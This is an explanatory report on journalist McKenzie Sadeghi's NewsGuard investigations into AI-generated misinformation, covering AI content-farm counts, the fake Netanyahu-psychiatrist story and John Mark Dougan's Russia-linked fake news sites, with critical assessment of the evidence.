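# McKenzie Sadeghi on AI-Generated Misinformation in Elections and Wars

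## Who McKenzie Sadeghi is and how NewsGuard identifies AI-made falsehoods

McKenzie Sadeghi is a journalist who has reported on false stories made with generative AI, software that produces text, images, audio or video on request. She did this work at NewsGuard, a company that rates news websites and catalogues false claims, and became its editor for AI and foreign influence. Her two main investigations concern an invented story about the Israeli prime minister's psychiatrist, which the website Global Village Space ran during the Israel-Hamas war, and a network of fake American news sites that John Mark Dougan ran from Moscow before the 2024 US election. Both cases bear on whether generative AI changed how falsehoods work in elections and wars or mostly added to their number, which researchers still argue about. The answer depends a good deal on how people find and count falsehoods, and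 Sadeghi's evidence came from NewsGuard's methods.

Sadeghi covered politics for Arizona PBS as a student at Arizona State University, earned a master's degree in journalism at Georgetown, and then worked as a fact-checker and reporter at USA Today, according to NewsGuard's staff page, *McKenzie Sadeghi*. There she covered falsehoods about COVID-19, elections and international conflicts, and checked posts for Meta, the owner of Facebook. In an interview for Information Today's *Are the Terms Misinformation and Disinformation No Longer Useful?* (2025), she recalled that fact-checkers could mark a post "False", "Altered", "Partially True" or "Missing Context", and that the public often took even "Missing Context" as a charge of misinformation. She said NewsGuard uses a stricter standard and catalogues only claims that evidence can prove false.

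She was NewsGuard's AI and foreign influence editor by July 2024, when The World's *Foreign actors stepping up propaganda ahead of US elections* (2024) introduced her with that title, and she later also directed the company's intelligence products. According to her Lawfare author biography, *McKenzie Sadeghi*, she was studying for a second master's degree, in cybersecurity, at New York University. By May 2026, NewsGuard's staff page described her role in the past tense, so the company's 2026 findings can be attributed to her only where she is named on them.

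### What NewsGuard sells

Steven Brill, a media entrepreneur, and Gordon Crovitz, a former publisher of the Wall Street Journal, founded NewsGuard in 2018. Its best-known product is a score out of 100 for each news site. Trained journalists award the points on nine criteria, which *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts in communications* (2022) lists with their weights. A site earns 22 points if it does not repeatedly publish false content and 18 if it gathers and presents information responsibly. It earns 12.5 each for correcting errors and for separating news from opinion, and 10 for avoiding deceptive headlines. The remaining 25 points are for disclosing who owns the site, who runs it, who writes for it and which items are advertising. NewsGuard considers that a site scoring 60 or above "generally adheres to basic standards of credibility and transparency". *Friends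 as Sensors* (2026), a study of misinformation on social media that uses the ratings, notes that they describe the source and not any single article.

The product closer to Sadeghi's work is the False Claim Fingerprints, a database of debunked claims. According to NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints*, it covers claims spreading in 102 countries and records more than 42,000 instances of them. Technology platforms, government agencies, cyberdefence firms and reputation managers license it. The Pentagon gave NewsGuard a $750,000 contract in 2021.

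In February 2023, NewsGuard also began offering its data to AI developers so that their chatbots would repeat fewer falsehoods. Chatbots are most likely to repeat falsehoods in a data void, a subject with so little reliable information online that false material dominates what a search or chatbot finds. Such voids are most likely before a claim has been publicly reported or fact-checked, and NewsGuard advertises that it flags high-risk claims that early 73% of the time. It is less clear how much AI companies use the data. Matt Skibinski, NewsGuard's chief operating officer, told the Washington Free Beacon for *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* that AI companies license only a subset about Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. Anthropic and Microsoft told the same outlet that they do not train their models on NewsGuard data.

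### How a false claim enters the database

According to NewsGuard's *False Claim Fingerprints Process*, analysts come across suspicious claims while rating the news sources that account for 95% of online engagement, monitoring known publishers of falsehoods with AI-powered tools, or reading state media in the original language. The team that follows Russian influence campaigns routinely checks more than 380 sources. NewsGuard sets up a separate rapid-response effort for an election or a war.

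NewsGuard then tags the claim "Claim Under Review" while an analyst looks for primary documents, public data, credible reporting and people who know the subject. If the evidence clearly shows that the claim is false, the analyst writes a report on what it alleges, why it is wrong, how it emerged and where it spread. Several layers of editors, including the two chief executives, check the report. NewsGuard leaves out claims that the evidence cannot settle.

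The analyst builds the "fingerprint" only after this. It consists of dozens of data points, such as the web addresses of examples, snippets of text, hashtags, the place and date of origin, and an estimate of the harm the claim could do. Customers feed these into their own software to find more copies of the claim, and analysts add new variants as they appear.

The database was called Misinformation Fingerprints until 2025. In July of that year, Sadeghi wrote a commentary explaining why NewsGuard was retiring "misinformation" and "disinformation" as its primary labels. Disinformation usually means falsehoods spread on purpose, while misinformation also covers those spread in error. Sadeghi argued that partisans on all sides had turned the words into political attacks, so using them often ended a conversation. The words also require a judgement about intent, which analysts often cannot make.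 Foreign propagandists can pick up an innocent rumour, and a state's story can pass through influencers and memes until it looks homegrown. NewsGuard now prefers to describe the content itself, for example as a false claim or as AI-generated or manipulated. The Taipei Times (2025) reported that researchers in the field were facing threats and accusations of liberal bias around this time, and that some were also choosing more neutral words.

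### How analysts decide that AI made it

Almost everything in that procedure is ordinary fact-checking. Whether AI made the false item is a separate and often harder question. A deepfake is AI-made or AI-altered audio, images or video that misrepresents a real person or event. Miscaptioned footage, which doesn't require AI, is real images or video presented as showing a different time, place or event.

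Three debunks on NewsGuard's AI tracking page, none of them by Sadeghi, show how the evidence varies. During the 2026 Iran war, people shared a picture of an Iranian missile with a Farsi inscription about "Epstein Island". NewsGuard ran a reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of a picture, and found that the original predated the war and had no writing on it. Two AI detectors also flagged the image, but the original is much stronger evidence. For a video of a supposed new iPhone charging port, the analyst relied more on detection software. Deepfake-O-Meter put the chance that AI had made the clip at 100%, and Hive put it at 76.4%. The clip's source, a TikTok account known for hoaxes about Apple, was further evidence. The third debunk concerned a picture that supposedly showed the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro with a bag over his head after his capture in January 2026. NewsGuard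 identified the prisoner as Saddam Hussein in 2003. That would make the picture a case of miscaptioning, yet it appears in a list of falsehoods "originating from artificial intelligence tools", so counting AI fakes from the list requires checking each entry.

AI detectors miss fakes and also mistake real content for fakes. According to its headline, a NewsGuard audit found that leading image-detection tools often declare authentic content fake. Such errors add to the liar's dividend, the advantage someone gains by dismissing authentic evidence as AI-made. NewsGuard lets analysts use "subject matter experts" as sources, which could include outside specialists in audio or image forensics, but it does not say how often analysts consult them.

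### Counting AI-generated news sites

For whole websites the company has a formal test. NewsGuard's original label was "unreliable AI-generated news site", meaning a site that publishes mostly AI-written news with little human oversight and does not say so. It now calls them "AI Content Farms". Under the rules in Sadeghi, Dimitriadis and colleagues' *Tracking AI-enabled Misinformation*, a site must meet all four of these conditions:

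1. Clear evidence shows that AI produces a substantial portion of the content.
2. Strong evidence shows that the site publishes it without significant human oversight.
3. The layout, name or other features could lead an average reader to assume that human journalists wrote it.
4. The site does not clearly disclose its use of AI.

The classic evidence for the second condition is a chatbot's error message in the middle of an article. When a chatbot cannot or will not complete a request, it returns a stock sentence saying so, and a site that publishes automatically will print that sentence as news. Such an error shows that a machine wrote the text and that nobody read it before publication. NewsGuard used these errors to make its first count in the spring of 2023. Analysts searched for phrases that chatbots commonly produce, then used text-classification software to check that AI had written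 most or all of a site, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *The rise of AI-generated news websites*. They found 49 sites in seven languages, as iTnews reported in *AI powering clickbait news sites*.

The weakness of the method is easy to see: it catches careless operators. Anyone who deletes the error messages drops out of view.

By 2 October 2024 the count had reached 1,075, which S&P Global (2024) described as more than double that of a year earlier. The latest total, from March 2026, is 3,006 sites in 16 languages. Between those dates NewsGuard adopted a new system, announced in NewsGuard (2026), that uses detection software from Pangram Labs to pick out likely sites. Analysts then confirm the results and remove false positives. The announcement lists three criteria instead of four, omitting human oversight, but the tracking page still listed all four a few days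 later.

This makes the trend hard to read. NewsGuard put the growth at 300 to 500 new sites a month and called it an acceleration, but its list grew by an average of about 114 a month from October 2024 to March 2026. Some of the recent jump may well be real, since such sites cost very little to run, but a better detector would produce a jump even if the number of sites stayed the same. The list is also incomplete. *He's found 15 000+ fake AI news sites* (Jordaan, 2026) reported on an investigator who had found more than 15,000 AI-generated news sites in French alone, five times NewsGuard's total for all languages. The two counts may not use the same definition, but a gap that wide suggests that NewsGuard's figure is a minimum.

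Most of these sites have little to do with elections or wars. Many exist to earn advertising money, which automated systems pay regardless of a page's content. NewsGuard has tied 358 of the 3,006 sites, or about 12%, to Storm-1516, Microsoft's name for a Russian influence operation that uses staged witnesses and fake news sites. The commercial sites can still help spread propaganda. One of them, CitizenWatchReport, published a false claim that two US senators had spent $814,000 on hotels in Ukraine. Russian state media repeated the claim, and large American social media accounts then spread it. This resembles narrative laundering, in which a false story passes through a chain of seemingly unrelated outlets until its origin is hidden.

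### What the methods can establish

NewsGuard's approach works well for showing that a particular falsehood exists, where it appeared, roughly when it started and how many views it received. In a typical report from November 2023, which The Daily Beast summarised in *NewsGuard*, analysts examined 30 posts about the Israel-Hamas war from ten X accounts they had already identified as repeat spreaders of misinformation. The posts had 92 million views in total, and advertisements from 86 brands, governments and other organisations ran beside them.

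The analysts went looking for false posts, so the 30 they found cannot show what share of all posts about the war were false. The claims database has the same limit. NewsGuard describes it as a catalogue of the "top" false narratives, and editors choose what goes in, so the proportion of AI-made entries depends on their choices as well as on what circulates online. To learn how common AI fakes are overall, a researcher would need to sample posts or claims without knowing in advance which were fake.

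Persuasion is even harder to measure. A view means only that a post appeared on a screen. Finding out whether the post changed anyone's mind would take an experiment or a survey comparing people who saw it with similar people who didn't, and NewsGuard's tracking includes neither. Erik Nisbet, a communication professor at Northwestern University, told S&P Global that everyday misinformation "has very small effects, and most people don't see it". He worried more about rare events with a large impact, and about the damage that exaggerated warnings do to confidence in elections.

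### Criticism and replies

The most persistent complaint is that the site ratings favour the left. In 2026 the Washington Free Beacon, a conservative outlet that NewsGuard rates at 80, pointed out that the state-owned China Daily scores 44.5 while the conservative American site Newsmax scores 20. Skibinski called this cherry-picking and replied that Fox News and the New York Post score well above China Daily. The Free Beacon also noted that Fox scores 20 points higher than the left-leaning MSNBC. Skibinski conceded that some of China Daily's false claims may be impossible to disprove because China controls information, and NewsGuard penalises only what it can disprove. That is a real flaw when comparing sites from different countries, though any rating system that requires evidence would share it.

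Right-leaning sources also score lower on average, at 26.4 compared with 60.6 for left-leaning ones, according to a summary of an audit of the ratings, *Best practices for source-based research on misinformation and news trustworthiness using NewsGuard*, though only a third of rated sources carry a political label. The gap could come from biased raters or from a real difference in how often the rated sites publish falsehoods, and the averages alone cannot separate the two. *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* (Lin, Lasser and colleagues, 2023) compared six sets of expert ratings, including NewsGuard's. The sets mostly agreed on which sites were better, with correlations between 0.32 and 0.86, so NewsGuard is unlikely to have a bias of its own. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison would not reveal a bias that all six sets shared.

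This dispute matters less for Sadeghi's investigations than it might seem, because they depend on whether particular stories were false, not on a site's score out of 100. Bias could still affect which falsehoods NewsGuard pursues, and its analysts can get facts wrong. When the Free Beacon challenged a supposed example of its own inaccuracy, Skibinski removed the example without admitting an error.

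The complaint has also reached the US government. In May 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which handles consumer protection and antitrust, demanded extensive records from NewsGuard. It later approved a merger of two advertising groups on terms that effectively barred the merged company from using NewsGuard's ratings. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, according to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*. In *Why We've Just Sued the Government*, NewsGuard said its ratings were non-partisan and its criteria fully disclosed, and argued that the Constitution would forbid the FTC's campaign even if that were untrue. The FTC denied any retaliation. It dropped the records demand in April, after similar settlements with three more advertising companies, and a judge refused NewsGuard an injunction. NewsGuard argued its appeal in October 2026,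 according to MediaPost's *NewsGuard Presses Bid To Block FTC From Enforcing Omnicom-IPG Merger Condition* (2026).

NewsGuard also profits from alarm about the problem it measures. X answered the November 2023 report by accusing the company of pressuring others to buy its services, and in March 2026 NewsGuard announced a "deluge" of AI sites while launching a paid product for avoiding them. NewsGuard argues that advertisers need this protection because they unknowingly fund these sites. Its incentive to find more sites does not prove that the count is inflated, and the French figure suggests that it finds too few. A more serious problem is that the total is hard to audit, because NewsGuard does not publish the full list of sites and outsiders must ask for access. Single hoaxes are easier to verify, since anyone can check them against the pages that carried them.

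## The false story about Netanyahu's psychiatrist in the Israel-Hamas war

In November 2023, a month into the war between Israel and Hamas, people around the world shared a story that Benjamin Netanyahu's psychiatrist had killed himself and left a note blaming the Israeli prime minister. The psychiatrist, Moshe Yatom, was fictional. Sadeghi (2023), in *AI-Generated Site Sparks Viral Hoax Claiming the Suicide of Netanyahu’s Purported Psychiatrist*, traced the story to an article that a Pakistani website had apparently produced with AI. Other fact-checkers investigated the story independently, so readers can check her account and see fairly precisely what AI contributed.

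### How the story spread

The story began as a satirical post that Michael K. Smith published on 8 June 2010 on Legalienate, a blog of "News, Commentary and Satire". It was about a psychiatrist, Yatom, worn out by nine years of treating Netanyahu. Ten days later, The Arabist's *Bibi satire* quoted a diary entry in which Netanyahu arrives for a session, refuses to leave, claims that the house is his and locks Yatom in the basement. Smith later told the Associated Press that he wrote the post to draw attention to "the hopeless insanity of Israeli policy", according to The Quint's *Satirical Blog Post Shared as News of Israel PM Netanyahu’s Psychiatrist’s Death*.

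Some readers believed the story or pretended to. Fars, an Iranian state-run news agency, reported the death as fact on 21 June 2010, citing the blog without mentioning that it was satire. Soch Fact Check, a Pakistani fact-checking group, found that the story had appeared on a Palestinian organisation's website two days later and on the Pakistan Defence forum in 2014.

On 6 November 2023, the Pakistani site Global Village Space ran the story under the headline "Israeli Prime Minister's psychiatrist commits suicide". Full Fact's *Claim Benjamin Netanyahu’s psychiatrist took his own life appears to come from* pointed out that the article placed the death in 2010, although the site may have added the year later. Many people shared only a screenshot of the headline and its November date, which made the death look recent.

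Iranian state television then picked up the story. Mohammadreza Shahbazi, a host on the state broadcaster's Channel Two, told viewers that Netanyahu's therapist had killed himself and referred them to Global Village Space for more. Sadeghi noted that Iranian state media had spent weeks portraying Netanyahu as mentally unstable.

She found the claim in 12 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Japanese and Portuguese. The two X posts she cited, from an anonymous account and from Jawhar Sircar, a member of the Indian parliament, had 8,400 and 6,000 views respectively. Soch Fact Check found posts that reached far more people, including one on X with more than 3.9 million views and another with 1.8 million. It also found 36 Instagram posts that had drawn over 188,000 likes and other interactions by mid-November.

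A TikTok video about Yatom's death had about 19,000 views. In it, what looked like an AI-generated presenter announced his "tragic passing" in front of a screenshot of the article. Anonymous websites published obituaries. When NewsGuard asked ChatGPT who Moshe Yatom was, it described his death on 6 November 2023, which was actually the article's date. ChatGPT's source was CountyLocalNews.com, another AI-written site. *Rise of the Newsbots* (Sadeghi and Arvanitis, 2023) had listed that site six months earlier, after a headline was found on it that included the words "Sorry, I cannot fulfill this prompt".

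### The evidence that AI wrote the article

Global Village Space never answered NewsGuard's questions, so Sadeghi had to infer that a chatbot wrote the article. The strongest evidence is the site's record. In *Plagiarism-Bot?*, Brewster, Wang and Palmer (2023) found that the site had published 17 articles containing chatbot error messages within six months. One, about the American football player Darren Waller, ended with a chatbot message about making the text "Google-friendly", and its opening reused phrases from a New York Times story. Someone had evidently pasted the Times story into a chatbot and asked for a rewrite.

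The wording of the psychiatrist article fits the same process. In several places it follows Smith's satire phrase by phrase, with synonyms swapped in:

| Smith's satire (2010) | Global Village Space (2023) |
|---|---|
| "a prominent Israeli psychiatrist" | "a renowned Israeli psychiatrist" |
| "cured the most extreme forms of mental illness" | "curing severe mental illnesses" |
| "found dead at his home in Tel Aviv" | "discovered dead in his Tel Aviv home" |
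| "the daunting challenge Yatom faced in seeking to guide it" | "the extraordinary challenges Yatom faced in attempting to guide his illustrious patient" |

Chatbots often produce this sort of text when asked to rephrase an article, but so do people who want to disguise copying. Sadeghi therefore asked ChatGPT to rewrite the satire for a general news audience. eNCA's *Proliferating 'news' sites spew AI-generated fake stories* reported that she told the news agency AFP the result was "very similar" to the published article. This shows that ChatGPT could have written the article, but it is weak evidence that it did, because any two rewrites of the same source will resemble each other. A better test would have included human rewrites, to see whether the article was closer to those or to ChatGPT's version.

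There are also reasons for doubt. Neither Sadeghi nor AFP mentioned an error message in the psychiatrist article. Global Village Space claims to have published more than 40,000 items in six years, or roughly 3,300 every six months, so the 17 articles with error messages would be about half a percent of its output. That is a minimum, since Brewster and colleagues thought they had missed dozens or even hundreds of other rewrites. Still, unlike the anonymous sites that make up much of NewsGuard's list, Global Village Space has a print magazine and a named chief executive, the television presenter Moeed Pirzada. Somebody there also removed the Waller article after NewsGuard complained and relabelled the psychiatrist story as satire, so people were managing the site at least some of the time.

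AI probably wrote the article, and Sadeghi's word, "appears", is about right. AFP's journalists left out that qualification and wrote that the story "was AI-generated".

Sadeghi's other inference, that the 2023 version of the claim started on Global Village Space, is weaker. Birdwatch Archive (2023), which preserves the corrections X users write through Community Notes, has a note from 8 November linking to a Thursday Times story. That story's web address is dated 5 November, a day before the Global Village Space article. If the date is accurate, another outlet had already revived the story, with or without AI. Global Village Space's version clearly spread more widely, though, since Soch Fact Check found that most posts linked to its article or included a screenshot of it.

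### What AI added

In 2010, Fars reported the satire as news within two weeks, without a chatbot and despite the jokes in the original. By November 2023, Israel and Hamas were at war, and far more people wanted to read something damning about Netanyahu.

The rewrite may have helped the story spread by putting it on a new page that looked like a news report, which made a convincing screenshot. But a person could have written that page in an hour. AI saved the site some labour, which matters if it publishes thousands of articles with little concern for whether they are true, but that doesn't explain why this one spread so widely. The most viewed X post had about 200 times the audience of the TikTok video with the AI presenter.

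Only the ChatGPT answer had no equivalent in 2010. Full Fact found that every search result for Yatom's name with the word "psychiatrist" concerned this claim, which made the name a data void. Someone who used a chatbot to check the rumour could therefore receive a confident confirmation with a link. Sadeghi reported only one such answer, so the case doesn't show how often this happened.

Ordinary users could also find the truth quickly. Birdwatch Archive (2023) also preserves a Community Note that an X user had written by 8 November, eight days before Sadeghi's report, identifying the article as a rewrite of the 2010 satire. The note about the Thursday Times, written the same day, corrected the date but treated the suicide as real.

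This makes Sadeghi's broadest statement hard to support. She wrote that the case demonstrated how generative AI tools were "already apparently being weaponized by bad actors to spread misinformation". Weaponising a tool means using it deliberately to do harm, but her own findings mostly suggest a financial motive. NewsGuard found no coordinated campaign apart from the Iranian broadcaster's involvement, and she thought it likely that content farms had noticed more people searching for Yatom and wanted the advertising revenue. Iran's broadcaster did use the story as propaganda, but nobody has shown that it helped write it.

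The false story already existed in 2010, so this case does not show a commercial site supplying a hostile state with a new falsehood. If commercial sites do keep producing falsehoods that such states can use, one could reasonably argue that the sites' intent hardly matters.

### The war's other false claims

Four days after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, NewsGuard (2023) launched a public tracker with 14 false or unsubstantiated claims that already had 22 million views in total. NewsGuard's *Misinformation Milestone of More than 100 Israel-Hamas War False Claims* (2024) reported 111 claims on 331 websites by March 2024 and included the psychiatrist hoax among its examples. In *Israel-Hamas War Tracking Center*, Sadeghi, Adams and colleagues counted 261 claims on 389 sites by 15 October 2025. The number of claims had more than doubled since March 2024 while the number of sites had grown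 by only 58, so many of the same sites seem to have kept publishing new falsehoods.

The tracker's public page describes ten of the claims in detail. Here is how they divide:

| Type | Number | Claims |
|---|---|---|
| Miscaptioned footage | 3 | A 2017 report on a Gaza make-up artist, shown as Palestinians faking injuries; a 2022 film shoot, shown as Israel staging a child's death; arrests in Azerbaijan, shown as Hamas capturing Israeli officials |
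| Doctored images or documents | 2 | Swastikas added to a flag that Israeli soldiers were holding; a White House memo altered to announce $8 billion in aid to Israel |
| Real footage called fake | 1 | A dead Palestinian child described as a doll |
| Mainly verbal claims | 4 | Proof that Israel caused the Al-Ahli hospital blast; Ukraine selling weapons to Hamas; Israel destroying a Gaza church; US taxpayers' money going to Iran |
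| AI-made | 0 | None |

NewsGuard selected these ten, and nearly all date from the first weeks of the war, so readers can't tell from them what the other 251 looked like. Sadeghi and colleagues did write that accounts on both sides had passed off AI-generated images as real. Two of the entries show how hard it is to fact-check during a war. NewsGuard apologised for overstating what three news organisations had concluded about the hospital blast. The church was intact when NewsGuard first checked, but an Israeli airstrike damaged its grounds on 19 October, so NewsGuard had to update the entry.

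Other organisations reached much the same view of AI's role that autumn. The Poynter Institute, a journalism nonprofit that runs a fact-checking site and a network of fact-checkers, reported in October that generative AI had "not been a major factor" (Poynter, 2023). It found that the vast majority of the images and videos fact-checkers had debunked were real footage from other places or earlier years. Mike Caulfield, who studies online falsehoods at the University of Washington, told Poynter that people film wars so heavily that anyone who wants a misleading clip has plenty to choose from. Tommaso Canetta of the European Digital Media Observatory also told DW's *Fact check* that there were few AI images compared with old pictures and videos.

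Some AI fakes did circulate during the war. In December, Poynter (2023) reviewed fact-checks from many countries and found AI pictures of Israeli soldiers who looked like models and of a tent camp for displaced Israelis. A crude deepfake of Joe Biden announcing a military draft, made before the war, had more than 675,000 views on TikTok. An AI image of a baby crying in bombed wreckage went viral in the war's first days, according to the Associated Press in WHYY's *Fake babies, real horror*. Many of the AI pictures were closer to posters than to forged evidence. Logically Facts' *Generative AI and misinformation on the Israel-Hamas digital frontline* described images meant mainly to win sympathy for one side, such as one of the footballer Cristiano Ronaldo holding a Palestinian flag.

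Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, told DW that the number of AI fakes was the wrong thing to measure, because a couple of images can reach an enormous audience. He is right that a count of fakes is a poor measure of their reach. The crying baby may be one such image, but the fact-checkers watching the war in 2023 didn't report an AI fake that changed its course.

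### Real images dismissed as AI

AI did more visible damage as an excuse to dismiss authentic material than as a way to deceive people. Hsu and Thompson (2023), in *A.I. Muddies Israel-Hamas War in Unexpected Way*, found the fakes "limited and largely unconvincing", but wrote that their existence was making people doubt real evidence. This effect is called the liar's dividend. The Anti-Defamation League, an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, documented an early case in *Generative Artificial Intelligence (GAI)*.

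On 11 October 2023, a spokesperson for Netanyahu said that rescuers had found beheaded babies in the Kfar Aza kibbutz, and Biden said he had seen photographs. Both governments then admitted that they could not confirm this. The next day, under pressure to prove that Hamas had killed infants, Netanyahu's office posted three photographs of dead babies.

Jackson Hinkle, an American commentator hostile to Israel, said that AI had generated the pictures. As proof, he posted a result from AI or Not, a free detection tool, labelling one of them AI-made. An anonymous user of the message board 4chan then produced a supposed "original" of that picture with a puppy in place of the body. Provereno, a fact-checking group, examined both versions and concluded that the version with the puppy was fake. Farid's team also analysed the photographs and found no sign of AI.

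The League's researchers ran two copies of the same photograph through AI or Not, which classed the one from Netanyahu's X account as AI-made and the one from Google image search as human-made. Hinkle's post had more than 22 million impressions, while a rebuttal by the YouTuber James Klüg had 156,000. Some Community Notes supported the claim that the photograph was AI-made, and others refuted it.

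The League saw people claiming that authentic photographs and videos were AI-made, but it could not confirm any large-scale campaign using AI-generated images at that point.

People dismissed real victims as fakes long before they could blame AI. The term "Pallywood", a blend of Palestine and Hollywood for the claim that Palestinians stage their suffering, comes from a 2005 documentary, and the Israeli government promoted the false claim about the doll. But an accusation of AI is easier to make, because it doesn't require a lookalike photograph or old film footage, and an unreliable detector can supply something that resembles proof. People can also use it against any side. In March 2026, social media users dismissed a real Netanyahu press conference as AI-made because one of his hands seemed to have six fingers, PolitiFact reported.

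## Russian fake news sites and faked audio in the 2024 US election and after

Global Village Space, which published the story about Netanyahu's psychiatrist, was probably run for advertising money. DC Weekly, which Sadeghi came across in late November 2023, had a political purpose. It looked like a local Washington news site but published invented stories about Ukraine, including one that the United States had bought President Volodymyr Zelensky a mansion in Florida. In *The Fugitive Florida Deputy Sheriff Who Became a Kremlin Disinformation Impresario*, Sadeghi (2024) linked DC Weekly and 166 other sites to John Mark Dougan, a former deputy sheriff who lives in Moscow.

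### How Sadeghi traced the sites to Dougan

In Florida, Dougan ran a website where people anonymously posted grievances and sensitive information about local officials. The FBI raided his home in March 2016, and he fled to Russia, which gave him asylum. Florida prosecutors charged him with wiretapping and extortion in 2018.

Researchers at Clemson University in South Carolina were the first to connect Dougan to DC Weekly. They found the site at an internet address in Moscow that belonged to him, and they worked with the BBC on a report published in December 2023. They also showed that the site's star reporter, "Jessica Devlin", did not exist. Her photograph was of Judy Batalion, a Canadian writer who had never heard of DC Weekly.

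Sadeghi then looked for related sites. Nearly all the ones she found used the same identification tracker as Falconeye.tech, a site connected to Dougan's personal website. They also shared Cloudflare nameservers, the systems that direct visitors to a web address. AntiBot4Navalny, an anonymous volunteer group that tracks Russian influence operations, told her that shared nameservers make a common account likely but don't prove it.

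She also exchanged WhatsApp messages with Dougan for months. He denied running any of the sites, but he repeatedly knew what was about to happen on them. In early 2024 she asked him about ChicagoChron, which had published a false story about Pfizer testing vaccines on Ukrainian children. He said he had heard that the site would disappear the next day, and it did. On 31 March he told her to expect news that Zelensky had bought Highgrove, King Charles's country house, and three days later a site called the London Crier published that story. One evening, several of the sites briefly named their founder as "U.R. McKenzie". These incidents are stronger evidence than the nameservers that Dougan was connected to the sites. Even if he didn't own them, he was evidently in touch with whoever did.

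NewsGuard had its own dispute with Dougan. In February 2023 it reported that he was reposting films by the Russian state broadcaster RT on YouTube, which then removed most of them. Dougan called Steven Brill, NewsGuard's co-chief executive, at home while posing as an FBI agent, and later posted aerial video of Brill's house. He admitted to Sadeghi that he had made the call. Her report came out six days before Brill's book about disinformation, which describes the episode. This conflict does little to weaken the findings, because Clemson, the BBC, the New York Times and others also traced sites in the network to Moscow.

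Sadeghi wrote that her attempts to find firmer evidence that the Russian government paid or directed Dougan "fell short". But she established that he was a regular guest on state television, that he had interviewed the Kremlin-appointed mayor of occupied Mariupol, and that he had joined a government-funded programme promoting life in Russia, which he called "an easy 2k". Russian embassies and state media often cited the sites. An unnamed French official told NewsGuard that the network belonged to Project Lakhta, an interference operation that the late mercenary leader Yevgeny Prigozhin had funded. Dougan denied the allegations.

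Sadeghi concluded that it "defies logic" that Dougan could work this way without state support. That is a fair inference, but support could mean asylum and access without orders or a salary. The phrase "Kremlin disinformation impresario" in her title suggests more than she proved. AntiBot4Navalny doubted that Dougan was in charge of much and called him "one of many cogs".

### How a false story about yachts reached Congress

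The sites were one part of a narrative laundering campaign, which hid where its false stories came from. In April 2024 Microsoft linked this method to Storm-1516, and NewsGuard regards Dougan as part of that operation. The best-known example is a story that people close to Zelensky had spent $75 million of American aid on two yachts. It moved in four steps:

1. In late November 2023, someone posted the claim in a video on a YouTube channel that had a few subscribers and no other videos, according to USM's *BBC*, which summarised the broadcaster's investigation.
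2. DC Weekly published it as news the next day. It added photographs of the yachts, Lucky Me and My Legacy, and documents that supposedly recorded their sale.
3. Tens of thousands of social media users repeated it. On 27 November Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, shared the claim and called aid to Ukraine "the most corrupt money scheme of any foreign war".
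4. On 11 December J.D. Vance, then a Republican senator, said on Steve Bannon's podcast that some people would cut Social Security so that "one of Zelensky's ministers can buy a bigger yacht".

Both yachts were still for sale. Swann's *Did Volodymyr Zelenskyy use US aid to buy yachts* lists fact-checks from Logically Facts on 1 December and the Associated Press on 4 December, so corrections were available a week before Vance spoke. Vance didn't mention DC Weekly and may never have seen it. By then the story was a rumour about Ukrainian corruption with no obvious author, which is the purpose of laundering it.

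These remarks show that the story entered the debate about aid to Ukraine, but not that it changed anyone's vote. A politician who already opposes the aid has good reason to repeat such a story.

People did most of the important work in such campaigns. They invented stories that fitted existing suspicions, found people to play witnesses, forged papers and got the results in front of influential accounts. The Clemson researchers documented this work behind an earlier story, which claimed that Zelensky's wife, Olena Zelenska, had spent $1 million at Cartier in New York. A Nigerian newspaper, The Nation, picked it up from a YouTube video of a supposed Cartier intern. Darren Linvill of Clemson used facial recognition to find that the woman lived in St Petersburg, according to Old Gold & Black's *Disinformation in the digital space*. He also found that a fake account called Woke Martin had spent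 a whole day sending right-wing influencers a link to the story.

Linvill and Warren's *Infektion's Evolution* (2023) described the campaign as a return to Soviet practice that modern technology, much of it simply the internet, had made faster, larger and cheaper. In October 2025, Maitland and Sadeghi's *The Disinformation Laundry in Action* traced another story, that Zelensky's inner circle was sending $50 million a month in stolen aid to the United Arab Emirates. The story went from a fringe Turkish website to Russian sites, then to Microsoft's news service MSN and a member of Congress, and then back to Russian media.

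### What AI did on the sites

AI mostly supplied the ordinary news around the invented stories. In a 2016 social media post, long before chatbots could do this work, Dougan wrote, "A fake-news site is nothing without real news." A visitor who clicked on a story about yachts would find a homepage full of news about crime, politics and foreign affairs.

The operators had a chatbot rewrite articles from real outlets and carelessly left traces of the process. Sadeghi found sections titled "Fox Politics Rewritten" and "Russian Publications Rewritten", and one article still contained a request to take a conservative line against the French government. Other articles ended with a note that the text favoured Donald Trump and the Republicans. The operators also had AI score stories for importance, presumably to choose which ones to run, and one Fox News article about the US tax authority got 75.

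The operators of CopyCop, Recorded Future's name for the network, also used AI to write the reporters' biographies. The cybersecurity company's *Russia-Linked CopyCop Expands to Cover US Elections, Target Political Leaders* (2024) counts 1,041 invented journalists on 120 new sites, most of which had exactly ten. The operators registered nearly all of these sites between 10 and 12 May 2024, just after Recorded Future had published its first report on the network. Exposure did them little harm because they could replace a site in minutes and fill it automatically.

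### DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI

DC Weekly existed before its operators used AI, so researchers could compare the two periods. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues, including Linvill and Warren, did so in *Generative propaganda* (PNAS Nexus, 2025). They downloaded a nearly complete record of the site before the BBC exposed it and analysed the 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

They dated the change to 20 September 2023. Until then, DC Weekly had copied articles word for word, largely from RT and the hyperpartisan American site The Gateway Pundit, and replaced their names with its own. From that day, searches for sentences from its articles found no match elsewhere, although the facts, quotations and pictures still came from other outlets. One article published that day included a statement that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it.

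Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had slowed in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier period before that as their baseline to avoid exaggerating the increase.

They then measured the range of topics. A statistical model estimated how much of each article belonged to each of 28 topics, and the team calculated the entropy of those shares, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of topic i. Entropy is zero if an article is entirely about one topic and rises as it spreads across several. The average rose from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose when they tried other numbers of topics. This shows that individual articles mixed more topics, but not necessarily that the site covered more of them. Entropy is an odd measure of a site's breadth, because a site with one article purely about football and another purely about tax would score zero.

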